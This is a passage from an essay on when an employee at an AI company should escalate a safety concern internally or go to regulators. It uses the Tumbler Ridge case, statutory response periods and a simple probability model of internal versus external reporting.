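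If the employees agreed not to call the police, no request was refused. If managers read the conversations and applied the company's threshold, they made a considered refusal, even though the outcome was terrible. A high threshold can reasonably be defended, since many people write about violence without intending any, and reporting them all would flood the police with false alarms and expose many private conversations. But if a team responsible for the company's image overruled the safety staff, it was answering a different question from the one the staff had asked. An employee who knew this would have had good reason to go straight to someone more independent.

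More evidence may come out. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI has also gone to court to challenge an order by the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). It lost a separate bid to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). The logs could help show how serious the warning signs were, but probably not who at OpenAI decided against calling the police, or why.

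Banning the account was also a partial fix, because it did nothing to protect the people the user might hurt. An employee who still thought her dangerous could have asked a more senior person to reconsider that same day, and explained why the threshold was wrong for this case. If that person had also refused, there would have been little point in appealing to the rest of the hierarchy, since any attack might have come within days. Calling the police would then have been an external report to the one body able to check on her. It would also have revealed a customer's private conversations against the company's decision, so the employee would have needed strong grounds for thinking the danger was real.

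Nobody could have known in June that the attack would come about eight months later, so it would be unfair to judge the decision only by its outcome. But the company had time to reconsider, and refusing because no threat is imminent is a poor reason never to revisit the question.

### Three weeks before a release

Suppose the engineer discovers the missing test three weeks before the release. The response periods in the law are then almost useless to her, because her company could meet every deadline and still answer too late. Under the EU directive, a substantive answer could come when the model had already been in use for about eleven weeks. California's monthly update and OpenAI's 30-day update could both come after the release as well.

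A single waiting period can't suit every concern because investigations take different amounts of time. Determining whether executives misled investors may take months of interviews, while checking whether a test ran takes an afternoon. The right wait also depends on how soon the harm could occur. A complaint that the lab has too few safety researchers can usually wait a few months. But if the company plans to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, someone has to stop the release before it happens, because nobody can recall the copies. The company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, though perhaps not before it has hurt someone.

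The engineer can instead work backwards from the release. If a regulator would need ten days to do anything useful, she must contact it by the eleventh day, which leaves the company up to eleven days to answer. She might give the safety team five days to check the logs, and use the rest to try a director if the team doesn't reply. If only a week remained before the release, she would have no time to try the company first, and should write to the company and the regulator on the same day.

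Fixed periods are still useful as an upper limit, because a company could otherwise claim indefinitely that it was still investigating. Three months seems a sensible limit for a concern that isn't urgent. Waiting too long can also reduce an employee's whistleblower award. The SEC cut eight awards for unreasonable delay in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with three the year before.

### A simple model

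Some arithmetic helps to show when one more internal attempt is worth making. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any lab. Let

- *p* be the chance that another internal attempt fixes the problem,
- *q* be the chance that an outside report would fix it if she made it now, and
- *r* be the chance that an outside report would fix it after the internal attempt had failed.

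If she goes outside now, her chance of success is *q*. If she tries inside first, she succeeds there with chance *p*, and otherwise she still has the outside report to fall back on. Her total chance is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Trying inside first therefore does better when

*p* > (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose *q* is 0.4. If a failed internal attempt would do little damage to the outside report, so that *r* is 0.3, the internal attempt needs only about a 14 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. If the attempt would let the manager tamper with the logs, so that *r* falls to 0.1, it needs about a 33 per cent chance. If *p* is 0.2, she should report internally first in the first case and go outside immediately in the second.

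The formula also shows why the number of attempts is a poor guide. Each attempt has its own *p*. A third email to the manager who ignored the first two might have a 2 per cent chance of working, and a first email to an independent director a 30 per cent chance. She could sensibly give up on the manager and still have good reason to write to the director.

An internal attempt could even help a later outside report. Among the callers in Vandekerckhove and Phillips's study who went to a regulator on their first attempt, 42 per cent said that nothing happened, compared with 31 per cent of those who went on their second attempt and 28 per cent on their third. Perhaps regulators take a concern more seriously once the company has had a chance to address it. If so, *r* could be as high as *q*, and any chance of internal success would justify trying. But each group had only 18 to 32 people, and those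 who persisted may have had stronger cases.

The model leaves out several things that should affect her decision, including the damage that going outside may do to the company and to people who did nothing wrong. Suppose this damage is a fifth as large as the benefit of fixing the problem. When *r* is 0.1, the chance of success she needs to justify an internal attempt then falls from 33 to 27 per cent, because a successful attempt would avoid the damage. This adjustment matters mainly for public disclosure.

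The formula also leaves out the harm she might suffer. If she would probably lose her job for reporting internally but not for making a confidential outside report, she may reasonably go outside even where the formula favours trying inside. And it omits the chance that she is wrong about the test and that somebody inside would tell her so.

The model also leaves out the option of reporting to both at once. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4, and the two chances are independent, doing both gives her a 52 per cent chance of success, compared with 44 per cent for trying inside first when *r* is 0.3. However, the outside report may have been unnecessary. The two chances are also unlikely to be independent in practice, since a company might act faster, or become more defensive, once it knows a regulator is involved.

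The biggest difficulty is that she doesn't know the numbers. She may only be able to place *p* between 5 and 40 per cent, a range that includes both thresholds. She often has more control over *r*. If she writes a dated account of what she saw and talks to her own lawyer before she approaches the manager, a failed attempt will do less damage to a later report. In the example, raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.3 more than halves the chance of success that the internal attempt needs.

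### What makes an attempt count

An attempt should count if the company had a fair chance to deal with the concern. That normally requires a specific written concern, a recipient who can act on it, a stated deadline and a record of the reply.

The engineer should name the model and the test, cite the rule that requires the test, explain how she knows it didn't run, and ask for a specific remedy, such as having the safety team run the test before the release or show her the result. A general complaint like "I'm worried about our safety culture" gives the recipient nothing to check. She should send her report to someone who can order the remedy, or to a channel that the company tells employees to use.

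The deadline should come with a reason, such as the release date, so that it doesn't read as a threat. Jones wrote specific letters to people with power, but he set no date for an answer, so he could never point to a day when Microsoft had failed to give one. If the reply comes in a conversation, the employee can follow up with a short email that says what she understood and asks for corrections. None of this requires copying confidential files.

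By this standard, her original report to her manager may not count as an attempt. If she mentioned the test in conversation and set no deadline, he could fairly say he hadn't realised she was waiting for an answer. She could fix this in ten minutes by writing to him and copying in the safety team.

She should also keep the missing test separate from any complaint about how the company has treated her. By the third attempt, the British callers most often used a formal grievance procedure, with about a quarter of them doing so. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think this procedure is unsuitable for whistleblowing because it requires the employee to prove a complaint, when she is a witness giving information to people whose job is to investigate it. If she puts both matters in one grievance, the company could settle her pay dispute without ever opening the logs.
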